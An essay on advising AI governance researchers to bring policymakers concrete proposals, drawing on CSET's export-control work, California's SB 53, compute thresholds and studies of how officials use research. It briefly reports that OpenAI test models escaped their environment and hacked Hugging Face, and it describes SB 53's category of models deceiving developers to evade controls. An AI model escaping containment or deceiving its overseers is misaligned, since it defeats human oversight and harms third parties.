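# Bringing policymakers solutions, not just problems: advice for AI governance researchers

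## What does the advice say, and who gives it?

AI governance research studies how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Think tanks, universities and nonprofits do most of it, drawing on political scientists, lawyers, economists, computer scientists and former officials. Its main readers are policymakers, meaning anyone who makes or drafts public decisions, including legislators and their staff, ministers, and the officials who write rules and run agencies. These readers have to decide what to do, and even a good description of a risk leaves them to work out the response on their own. Newcomers to the field are therefore often advised to bring policymakers solutions, not just problems. This advice comes from career advisers, think tanks and fellowship programmes rather than from any single text. They word it differently,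 and some only imply it.

The advice has two parts. Researchers should work on questions that decision-makers need answered, and they should offer proposals that somebody could carry out. A paper can do one without the other. For example, a good estimate of how many restricted chips smugglers get into China answers a question that export-control officials have, but it doesn't recommend anything. Governments could in principle adopt a complete draft charter for a world AI agency, though perhaps none of them is wondering how to write one.

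The advice is usually aimed at papers that describe a danger without recommending a policy. This work, known as problem framing, establishes what the problem is, how serious it is and how to understand it. It can still help a policymaker who wants to know whether the danger is real.

### Asks and proposals

A "solution" for a policymaker can mean an ask or a proposal. An ask is a single action that a researcher or advocate requests of a particular policymaker, such as signing a statement or sponsoring a bill. A proposal is a policy design that sets out who must do what, who checks, and what happens if they don't comply. An ask doesn't require a proposal, since a senator can sign a statement about AI risk when no policy design exists. Researchers also sometimes publish detailed proposals online without working out which office has the power to adopt them or what to ask of that office.

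Some of what the field publishes as policy sets a goal without the detail needed to carry it out. Luke Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, listed a dozen goals for the United States while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety and governance work. One was to track the development of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) and require a licence for it. A reader can agree with that goal without knowing which agency would issue the licence, how large a model would need one, or what would happen to a company that went ahead without it. Muehlhauser acknowledged that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail to implement it immediately. Congressional staff had roughly this gap in mind in 2023 when they asked visiting advocates for draft bills.

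### Little time and short windows

The simplest reason for the advice is that policymakers are busy. Jason Matheny worked in government before he became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled making high-stakes decisions about new technologies with less data and analysis than he would have liked, often because of time pressure and sometimes because he could not reach the right experts. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that governments and AI companies must make increasingly consequential decisions, often while short of staff and key kinds of expertise. If a researcher brings them only a problem, they must find the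 solution themselves, which is the hardest part of the job and one they have little time for.

Timing is a second reason, and the standard account of it comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. He wanted to know why an idea that had made no progress for years would suddenly become law. His answer was that three processes run at the same time, largely independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, because of a disaster, say, or a worsening statistic. In the second, specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks propose, criticise and combine policy ideas, and drop most of them. The ideas that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would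 have to vote for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

A policy window is a short period in which the three processes meet and change becomes possible. A crisis or a new administration can open one. It closes when attention moves on, when key people leave, when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or when nobody has a workable option ready. The last of these is the one that matters for researchers, because designing a policy is slow, and someone who starts on the day the window opens will probably finish after it has closed.

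People who cite Kingdon to urge preparation tend to leave out his view that advocates of a policy often have their solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. So officials in a hurry may adopt a proposal because it is ready, whether or not it fits the problem.

### The case of CSET and export controls

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work. Its career review, *AI policy and strategy research*, opens with an example of such readiness. When CSET started in 2019, AI policy was a niche subject and most policymakers were not thinking about AI, but the centre's researchers began work on export controls, data protection and cybersecurity. AI development later sped up, and when the government needed expertise, they could provide it. They testified to Congress on how useful hardware controls might be, news coverage cited their reports, and the centre's founding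 director went on to advise the president on technology and national security.

The early papers were specific enough that an official who disagreed would know what to disagree with. Saif Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, pointed to photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, as a key constraint on China's ability to make leading-edge chips. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential machines, so a small group of allied governments could restrict their sale together. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* advised controlling the chipmaking equipment first and leaving the AI chips themselves for later, since controls on chips alone would push the targeted countries to build their own factories.

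On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration announced broad controls on exports to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the controls stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips there. Muehlhauser noted that the controls also covered chipmaking equipment.

The story supports the advice, though less neatly than 80,000 Hours' telling suggests. Some of the demand already existed. Matheny said at the time that he had chosen AI because policymakers' demand for analysis had been growing for four years, much faster than think tanks could meet it. Both accounts can be true if most of Washington was indifferent but a few national-security offices were interested. In that case, CSET was answering a question some officials already had as much as foreseeing one they would have later. It is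 also unclear how much the papers influenced the controls. Three years passed between Khan's brief and the controls, and the final package covered the chips that CSET had first advised leaving alone. One obvious route of influence was CSET's former director moving to the White House, where he would not have needed the papers to know what CSET had found.

### The shortage before 2023

Few others in the field had anything comparable to offer. In 2021 Muehlhauser had written that it was hard to know which policy goals, if achieved, would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from very powerful AI. The argument that strategy research had to come first had been circulating since at least 2017. It made sense for people who shared Muehlhauser's view and had heard this argument to hold back from making requests of government, but doing so left them with little to say to anyone who took the problem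 seriously and wanted to help.

In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, the American columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022), who writes about policy, wanted to hear what government should do about the danger that AI might cause human extinction. The answer had long been to "worry more". He thought part of the difficulty was that nobody could see whom to regulate, because the relevant players were the entire global AI research community. He was encouraged by the idea of a chokepoint in chip manufacturing. Factories that make the most modern chips all depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

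Yglesias published this on September 28, 2022, nine days before the export controls and almost three years after Khan had drawn attention to the same part of the supply chain. So the shortage he complained of was partly due to poor communication between two groups. CSET had written about lithography as a matter of American competitive advantage over China, while people worried about extinction were having a separate discussion, and it took years for an idea to pass from one group to the other.

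By April 2023 Muehlhauser was ready to name his twelve goals, and he remarked that much had changed in two years. People who followed the field disagree about what had changed. Some think the basic research had finally matured enough to show what to request. Others credit ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its successor model GPT-4. They think officials suddenly wanted suggestions, and researchers shared thoughts they already had.

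Muehlhauser's post fits the second view better. He wrote that none of the ideas was original to him and that he was publishing them because many people had been asking after recent AI advances. He added that experts had begun to draft details for most of them, so the supply of detailed proposals was growing too, though demand seems to have grown faster. Some people who worked on AI policy in those years also blame funders. They say funders treated the lack of concrete suggestions as a reason to avoid officials, even though suggestions become concrete through talking to officials.

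A year later the gap remained. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), Garfinkel wrote that leading institutions felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, and that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply". An annual report is partly an appeal to donors, and he went on to present GovAI as the remedy, which is a reason to discount his claim slightly. But he was describing the months after 28 countries had met in Britain for the first global AI Safety Summit and the United States had issued a long executive order on AI, by which time any window for influencing policy was open.

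### What researchers hear now

Much of the current guidance appears in job adverts, fellowship pages and annual reports, which reach more people than the posts do. GovAI received about 9,700 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2024, up from 670 the year before, and took 36 fellows.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, comes close to stating the whole advice outright. According to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows respond to "priority policy windows", and their work can include drafting briefings and proposals, reviewing draft legislation and helping with technical guidelines. Fellows on the research track agree on a question with a supervisor in the first weeks and carry it through to evidence-based conclusions. An applied track is for people who would rather do hands-on policy work than write one long paper. By IAPS's account,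 a fellow in 2024 wrote recommendations on two texts that government was already working on: the Secure AI Act, then a bill before the US Senate, and a draft guidance document from NIST, the federal standards agency.

The Federation of American Scientists, an older science-policy group, is just as direct. It devoted a six-month fellowship in 2025 to AI safety and had the fellows write "timely, actionable proposals".

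CSET accepts the advice in part. Its 2025 job advert, *Director of Analysis*, describes how the centre picks its questions. The director combines researchers' own initiative with direction from the top, and sets the agenda with the intended audience in mind, which includes funders as well as policymakers. Candidates should be good at spotting important policy questions and at seeing how an analysis might contribute to "actionable recommendations". That wording also allows for a paper that only provides facts for someone else's recommendations.

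Helen Toner, who became interim head of CSET in 2025, described closer involvement with policymakers in ChinaTalk's interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). Her colleagues seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET staff helped by asking officials how they would implement the controls and whether they had the information to do so.

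CSET also works on issues that policymakers have not yet raised. In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Toner described a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a subject much discussed among AI insiders but largely missing from policy conversations. Participants agreed on some points, clarified where they actually disagreed, and listed the data they would need to go further. The workshop framed the problem, and CSET presents it as preparation for advice it may give later.

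GovAI only implies the advice. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows choose a topic with an audience relevant to AI governance in mind, and get help deciding which project and kind of output would be most valuable. The selectors look for even-handed research and judgement about which directions are feasible. GovAI's *Research Fellow* page, which covers more senior posts, specifies work with "direct relevance to governance and policy" and lists advising policymakers as a possible duty. Neither page requires researchers to recommend anything.

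80,000 Hours gives the broadest version of the advice. In its career review, it calls for "concrete policies" against the largest risks from advanced AI, and urges researchers to start on them even before anyone knows what those risks will be. This is a strong form of the argument from policy windows, perhaps too strong, since a policy for an unknown risk can hardly be very concrete. 80,000 Hours also lists questions that policymakers face and cannot answer alone, such as how to govern computing power and which evaluations to require before a company deploys a model. These are real questions, but they are broad enough to occupy a whole research field, and an official with a bill to amend would have a narrower one. Of the four kinds of useful research that 80,000 Hours describes, only one is working out specific policies. The others are studies of what is politically and technically achievable,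 technical work that informs policy, and forecasting.

These organisations are connected, so their agreement should count for less than if they had reached the same view independently. 80,000 Hours recommends CSET, GovAI and IAPS as places to work, and says its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was also GovAI's largest funder as of 2024, and it employed Muehlhauser when he wrote his list.

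80,000 Hours encourages AI governance research but warns that, according to several experts who spoke to its staff, a lot of it may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear, and even after a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference or whether the policy was any good. 80,000 Hours suggests that researchers reflect and ask others in the field which areas have the most potential. This is sensible, but a researcher could follow it exactly and still choose a topic without ever having spoken to a policymaker.

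## What makes a proposal concrete enough to use?

Nobody could have enacted Muehlhauser's twelve goals as he wrote them. Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that wrote model legislation, meaning bills that outsiders draft for legislators to adopt or adapt. He thinks goals like Muehlhauser's become usable proposals once they specify who must act, what they must do, who decides whether they have done it, and what happens if they have not.

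### Four questions for one idea

Hardly anyone would object to the idea that AI companies should report dangerous incidents, partly because it doesn't yet require anyone to do anything.

The phrase "AI companies" covers both OpenAI and a start-up that puts another company's chatbot on dentists' websites. A drafter can narrow it by setting a threshold for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model) or for a score on a performance test, or by listing the five or ten largest developers. Any of these will misclassify a few companies. Green-Lowe thinks vagueness is worse, because companies nobody had in mind will complain, while some of the intended ones will ignore the rule and later claim they were confused. A number also gives opponents something to bargain over. He imagines a cage-free rule for anyone who sells more than 100 eggs a year. If small farmers object,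 the rule's advocates can offer to raise the figure to 100,000, and if no figure would satisfy the farmers, their real concern probably wasn't the size of their farms.

The duty needs an active verb and a defined object. Governments can require companies to test, publish or report, but they can't usefully order them to "be safe". A duty to report any "dangerous incident" has a usable verb, but its object is too vague, since a company could take it to mean anything from a rude answer to a mass poisoning. The drafter has to define the term and specify how soon the report is due, what it must contain and where it goes.

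Somebody, not necessarily a government, must then decide whether the company has complied. For example, the Marine Stewardship Council, a nonprofit, decides whether seafood suppliers meet the standard for its label. Green-Lowe wrote that he could not think of any body that ruled on AI safety requirements, which he saw as a serious gap in the field's work. His remark is out of date, because the European Commission has had the power since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

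Finally, breaking the rule has to have a consequence, and Green-Lowe warns drafters to think about the one people expect in practice. Speeding can carry jail time in America, but judges almost never impose it on a sober driver who has hurt nobody, so few drivers worry about it. A company might likewise disregard a large fine if nobody was likely to learn of the incident, so the enforcer needs the staff and powers to detect such incidents.

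A first draft of a rule might require any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell a named state office within 72 hours whenever one of its models breaks into an outside computer system or causes death or serious injury. The office could demand the company's records and would decide whether a report was due. A company that failed to report would pay $100,000 for each day of delay. These figures are illustrative and any of them could be wrong, but they are specific enough for a critic to identify which ones are.

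### What California enacted

California has a law on the same subject, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It requires AI developers to report incidents, among other duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

| | Illustrative draft | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | "Frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train such a model |
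| What they must do | Report within 72 hours any break-in, death or serious injury that a model causes | Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Who decides | A state office with access to company records | The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports; only the Attorney General can sue |
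| What happens if they don't | $100,000 for each day of delay | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it, so the last of Green-Lowe's questions has no clear answer for such companies. For large developers, the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, a much weaker threat than the Commission's 3%.

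A California Assembly committee added yearly third-party audits to an earlier version of the bill, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits, but large developers must publish a framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

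The biggest difference is in what counts as an incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

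A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody and did modest damage, the incident would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California found that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's first AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. The company had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers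 to monitor models still in training or evaluation, and it wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information.

The illustrative draft would have covered the hack, but it was written with hindsight, which made it easy to remember to include break-ins. A drafter without hindsight can at least test a definition against a dozen imagined incidents to see which ones it misses.

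### From a general idea to a bill

Most policy papers answer only some of the four questions. Muehlhauser's suggestion of a licence for frontier AI development answers almost none. Green-Lowe compares two ways of writing about AI chips. A paper can remark that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register their location, or it can recommend that the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of every Nvidia A100 and H100 chip. The second is easier to attack, but an official could start work on it.

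*An Early Warning System for AI*, from the Federation of American Scientists, is his example of a white paper that is specific enough. It gives a budget, an estimate of the staff needed, an administrative home for the new office and a step-by-step account of who would do what. It has no bill text, but a legislator who liked the idea could send the paper to Congress's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers would turn it into a bill.

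Bill text has the most detail, though a useful bill can be three pages long. Textbooks that cost about $50 teach the style, and legislators have professional help with the formatting. Deciding what the bill should say takes longer. A researcher writing a paper can list considerations that might change a recommendation, but someone drafting a bill has to name an agency and a deadline and leave the doubts out. Some decisions remain even after a bill becomes law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, discusses what California still has to settle under SB 53, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how to triage information about incidents.

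Having to settle the details of a proposal can turn up facts that a researcher would not otherwise look for. When CAIP discussed its model bill in Washington, people often asked which cabinet department would run the proposed enforcement office. CAIP's staff studied the organisation charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and talked to people at NIST, which is part of Commerce. They learned that NIST does not regulate and did not want to host any enforcement. A literature review would probably have missed this, since academics rarely write about what NIST wants. A phone call to NIST would have been enough, but a researcher has little reason to make one until a draft has to name an agency. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

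Drafting can also bring out disagreements. Anthony Cimino, head of federal affairs at the AI developer Anthropic, said the company had promoted a policy framework for months when federal policymakers wanted to know how it would look as a bill (quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, 2026). The company shared draft text with a few congressional offices, and the text leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Cimino added that the draft left out some of the company's newer ideas, about pacing AI development, because staff were still working out whether those ideas could become policy language.

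### Numbers go out of date

Precise numbers can become outdated, and the 10^26 threshold already has. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) that the company had used less compute than this to train most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that relied on this threshold to cover the most capable models would miss several of them.

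Whether a model crosses California's threshold depends on which computing the law counts. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning. A company could therefore make a model look smaller by counting only the first stage. California's SB 53 prevents this by counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The two counts therefore seem to match, and most of the 2026 Claude models probably fall below the threshold. Some doubt remains because SB 53 doesn't mention the computing used to generate training data with other models.

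If even one of Anthropic's models is above the line, Anthropic is a frontier developer and the law applies to it. But it has to report incidents only for models above the line. For its other models, the law encourages reports but doesn't require them. The whistleblower protections are broader, because they also cover an employee of a frontier developer who warns of catastrophic risk from one of its smaller general-purpose models.

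Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, the figure the EU already uses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the higher figure for SB 53's failure to cover the Hugging Face hack, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much computing other developers use. The law's wording suggests that a lower threshold would not have been enough, because the hack would still have had to fit the narrow definition of an incident, however much computing OpenAI's models took. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a 10^25 threshold could impose costs on smaller developers, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

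A fixed computing threshold can come to cover too many models or miss capable ones. As developers use more computing, more models cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 10^25 fifteen months later, at the end of 2026. Anthropic's proposal would therefore roughly restore the law's original reach, but somebody would have to lower the threshold again in early 2028.

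A drafter can plan for definitions becoming outdated by writing a review into the law. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, and advise the legislature on any changes. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can readily predict whether they will cross a compute threshold, but outsiders struggle to verify it because companies usually keep their training figures secret. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays the same until legislators act. Letting an agency change it by regulation would be faster, but would give officials more power over which companies the law covers.

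### One option or several?

Green-Lowe wants researchers to pick the best proposal and defend it. In his view, every minute that politicians spend sifting through alternatives is one they can't spend winning votes for a finished bill.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes a different role in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He imagines a visitor to a town who asks where to eat. An advocate names one restaurant, while an honest broker describes all the options and lets the visitor choose. Pielke accepts advocacy, and objects mainly to experts who present their own preference as if science required it. He thinks experts can just answer factual questions when people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain. When values conflict or uncertainty is high, experts need to choose between advocacy and brokering, and both conditions are common in AI governance. An honest broker writing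 about AI incidents might compare three policies (mandatory reporting to a state office, confidential reporting to an industry body, and stronger protection for whistleblowers) and explain what each would cost and which incidents it would miss.

These roles conflict less than they seem to. Listing a vague option alongside others doesn't make it more useful, so an honest broker has to answer Green-Lowe's questions for each option. Officials who advise a minister often set out the options and then recommend one, and a researcher can do the same. The main obstacle is the amount of work, and Pielke himself thought groups with varied views make better brokers than individuals do. A researcher working alone can reasonably develop one design in full, as long as they also explain which alternatives they rejected and why.

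American researchers may also hold back because they think the law forbids them to recommend anything. Most US think tanks are 501(c)(3) charities, which can't support or oppose candidates and can do only limited lobbying. But federal regulations exempt nonpartisan research from the lobbying limits. Such research may take a position, even on a particular bill, if it includes a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own view. It also can't directly urge readers to contact legislators. A charity's analyst can write, for example, that banning exports of one chip achieves little while a close substitute remains legal. Advice to an agency about its own rules doesn't count as lobbying either, because the limits concern legislation.

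Giving a senator's office a draft bill and asking the senator to sponsor it generally counts as lobbying. Public charities may do this within their limits, but private foundations face much stricter rules. Technical advice is exempt if a legislative committee requests it in writing, but a single staffer asking a visitor for a draft bill doesn't meet that requirement.

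## Do policymakers make more use of research that comes with a proposal?

In May and June 2023, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staffers. Some staffers asked for draft bills, but the researcher hadn't brought one. Orpheus (the researcher) and hath, both pseudonyms, discuss how the meetings went in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

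Orpheus was writing a response to a federal consultation about AI and used meetings with staffers to test its ideas, including a licensing system for frontier models. Many staffers asked to see the idea as a short bill. Orpheus came away thinking that people take a visitor with draft legislation more seriously, and wished the consultation response had been much shorter than its 20-odd pages.

Staffers also had far more basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier AI. Only about a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's, and most lacked the time or desire to lead on AI. Many of those who asked for a draft therefore probably had no immediate use for it. They may have wanted to know that the visitor had thought the idea through, or preferred to read policy in the form they were used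 to.

Orpheus thought most of the trip's value came from finding allies, including roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill. Orpheus had also helped draft CAIS's public statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contained no policy proposal, but Orpheus guessed that it had over 100 times the impact of many other projects.

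García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes using the same statement in Britain. As a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group, she briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks. She would hand them the list of people who had signed the CAIS statement, which includes Nobel laureates and the heads of the largest AI companies, and explain the signatories' concerns. One in three lawmakers agreed to publicly support ControlAI's campaign "when presented with a clear ask".

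The lawmakers who agreed acknowledged the concern that AI might cause human extinction, and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. The campaign didn't give them a drafted policy to endorse. The figure therefore supports making a specific request, but it is weak evidence on whether the request should come with a proposal. A proposal might have reduced the number of signatures, since a lawmaker who wants regulation in general can still dislike a particular regulator.

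ControlAI has since taken a bigger request to Washington, a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI. It reports arguing for the ban in over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It has also helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. These figures measure the group's effort, not how many legislators it has persuaded.

Advocates write reports like these, and those whose meetings went badly have less reason to publish. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Orpheus and García Martínez both warn that politeness makes reactions hard to read, so they looked for signs of interest such as introductions to colleagues. The main limitation is that there is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same lawmakers would have acted after a briefing without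 a request. Lawmakers can also hardly join a campaign without being asked.

### Advice with little testing behind it

Researchers in other fields have been giving each other similar advice for decades, based on similar evidence. In 2019, Oliver and Cairney systematically reviewed this advice in *The dos and don’ts of influencing policy*. They searched three academic databases and a selection of journals and websites, and kept 86 publications with tips on how academics and policymakers could work together better. Most were blogs, letters and editorials. They sorted the tips into themes, then compared them with what political scientists know about policymaking and the use of evidence.

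They boiled the advice down to eight recommendations:

- do high-quality research
- make it relevant and readable
- understand how policymaking works
- be accessible to policymakers, and engage with them routinely, flexibly and humbly
- decide whether to be an advocate or an honest broker
- build relationships with policymakers, and agree on ground rules
- be entrepreneurial, or find someone who is
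- keep asking whether to engage at all, and whether it is working

Bringing a proposal isn't one of the eight recommendations Oliver and Cairney identify, but it comes up in the advice on whether to be an advocate or an honest broker. The publications they reviewed disagree on this. Some tell researchers to recommend particular policies, while others express doubt that academics are the right people to design policy options. Oliver and Cairney found similar conflicts throughout. The publications advise researchers to make simple, definitive statements but also to convey complexity. Some recommend changing how policymakers see a problem, and others recommend addressing the problem as policymakers already see it. Hardly any define "policy-relevant", although nearly all tell researchers to be it.

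Little evidence supports the tips. Most of the tips come from people who consider themselves successful at influencing policy, and people who did the same things without success are unlikely to be asked to write about it. The publications often cite each other, sometimes in identical words, which makes the advice look better supported than it is. Oliver and Cairney found few studies that had tested whether any of the strategies work.

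Readers largely ignored these criticisms and shared the list. In a later post for UPEN, a network of British universities that work with policymakers, Cairney and Oliver complained that they had "become part of the problem". They reprinted the tips with a warning beside each one. Next to the advice on readability, for example, they cautioned against assuming that a one-page summary will have any effect.

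### What readers value and what they pass on

A few studies have looked at how policymakers respond to different kinds of research. One of the earliest was a 1970s survey about mental health research by the sociologist Carol Weiss. It covered federal and state policymakers, administrators of mental health facilities, and researchers, according to notes from a talk she gave, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*. *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), by Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas, reports the answers of 155 decision-makers, who read summaries of real studies and rated the studies' characteristics and how useful they would be.

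Weiss and Bucuvalas concluded that decision-makers apply two tests to research on a relevant subject. The truth test is whether they can trust the research, either because its methods are good or because its results fit what they already believe. The utility test is whether it gives them some direction. A study could do that by showing them a feasible change to make, or by challenging current policy and offering a new way to see the problem.

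This is good evidence that officials value guidance for action, but it also shows that they value other things. A paper can pass the utility test without recommending anything if it convinces an official that the present approach is based on a mistake. That fits Weiss's earlier argument, summarised by Conaway, that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. However, the 1980 results are ratings of usefulness, and an official can rate a study as useful without using it.

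*What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised experiment that came closer to testing the effect of a recommendation. Of the more than 75,000 people invited, mostly subscribers to development research services, 807 volunteered and were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups received a short brief on whether farming programmes, such as home gardens, improve children's nutrition. One of these received only the brief, another also received an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, an expert who had co-written the underlying review, and the third received the same piece attributed to an unnamed research fellow. The fourth group, the control, received a brief on a different subject.

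The nutrition brief raised the share of people who formed an opinion about how strong the evidence was by 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the programme. It had no clear effect on the average rating, and readers who already had a view mostly kept it. Adding the opinion piece made no difference to these results.

Readers in both groups that received the opinion piece more often planned to tell someone about the brief's message, and those who saw Haddad's name on the piece also more often planned to send the brief to someone else. But when Beynon and colleagues compared everyone who got the nutrition brief with the control group, they found no significant difference in how many intended to change their own policies or practice.

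So a clear opinion may help a paper get passed on, which matters if it has to reach a senior staffer through a junior one. The experiment is weaker evidence about proposals, because an opinion piece doesn't have to say who should do what. The underlying review was also inconclusive, and the researchers acknowledged that a brief with firm, actionable recommendations might have done better. Only half the volunteers answered the first follow-up survey, and most of the original volunteers worked for aid organisations, charities or universities. The researchers relied on what volunteers said about themselves. To check for boasting, they asked about an invented expert, and about one volunteer in twenty claimed to know of him.

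### What governments adopt

Two larger studies looked at what governments did. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly selected 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to raise tax revenue. The presenter showed an example letter, explained which features had worked in earlier trials, such as stating the deadline and mentioning fines, and gave estimates of how much the letters had increased payment. Mayors left with a printed brief.

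This is close to what advocates of proposals recommend, because the mayors learned what to do and how to do it, and had the power to do it. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. About 32% of municipalities in the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was about four points.

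The session combined evidence, a recommendation and a template, and the control group got none of them, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Hjort and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a recommendation alone would have worked as well. It is equally possible that the evidence produced the effect and the template added nothing.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials could buy the results with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States. Officials who became more optimistic about the programmes after seeing the findings were then willing to pay more for practical advice on how to run one. This suggests that, at least in this case, being convinced that a policy works increased the demand for instructions.

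Policymakers often fail to adopt even proposals that are ready to use. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. In each trial, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, had helped a city department write or revise a letter, email or similar message, such as one encouraging people to pay their bills on time. City staff had helped to design the message, their lawyers had cleared it, and the department had already sent it out once. Yet the cities adopted only 27% of the messages.

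The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had appeared to make things worse. Adoption depended most on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) when the message was new. Academics and behavioural specialists predicted a gap of about 11 percentage points, a fifth of the actual one.

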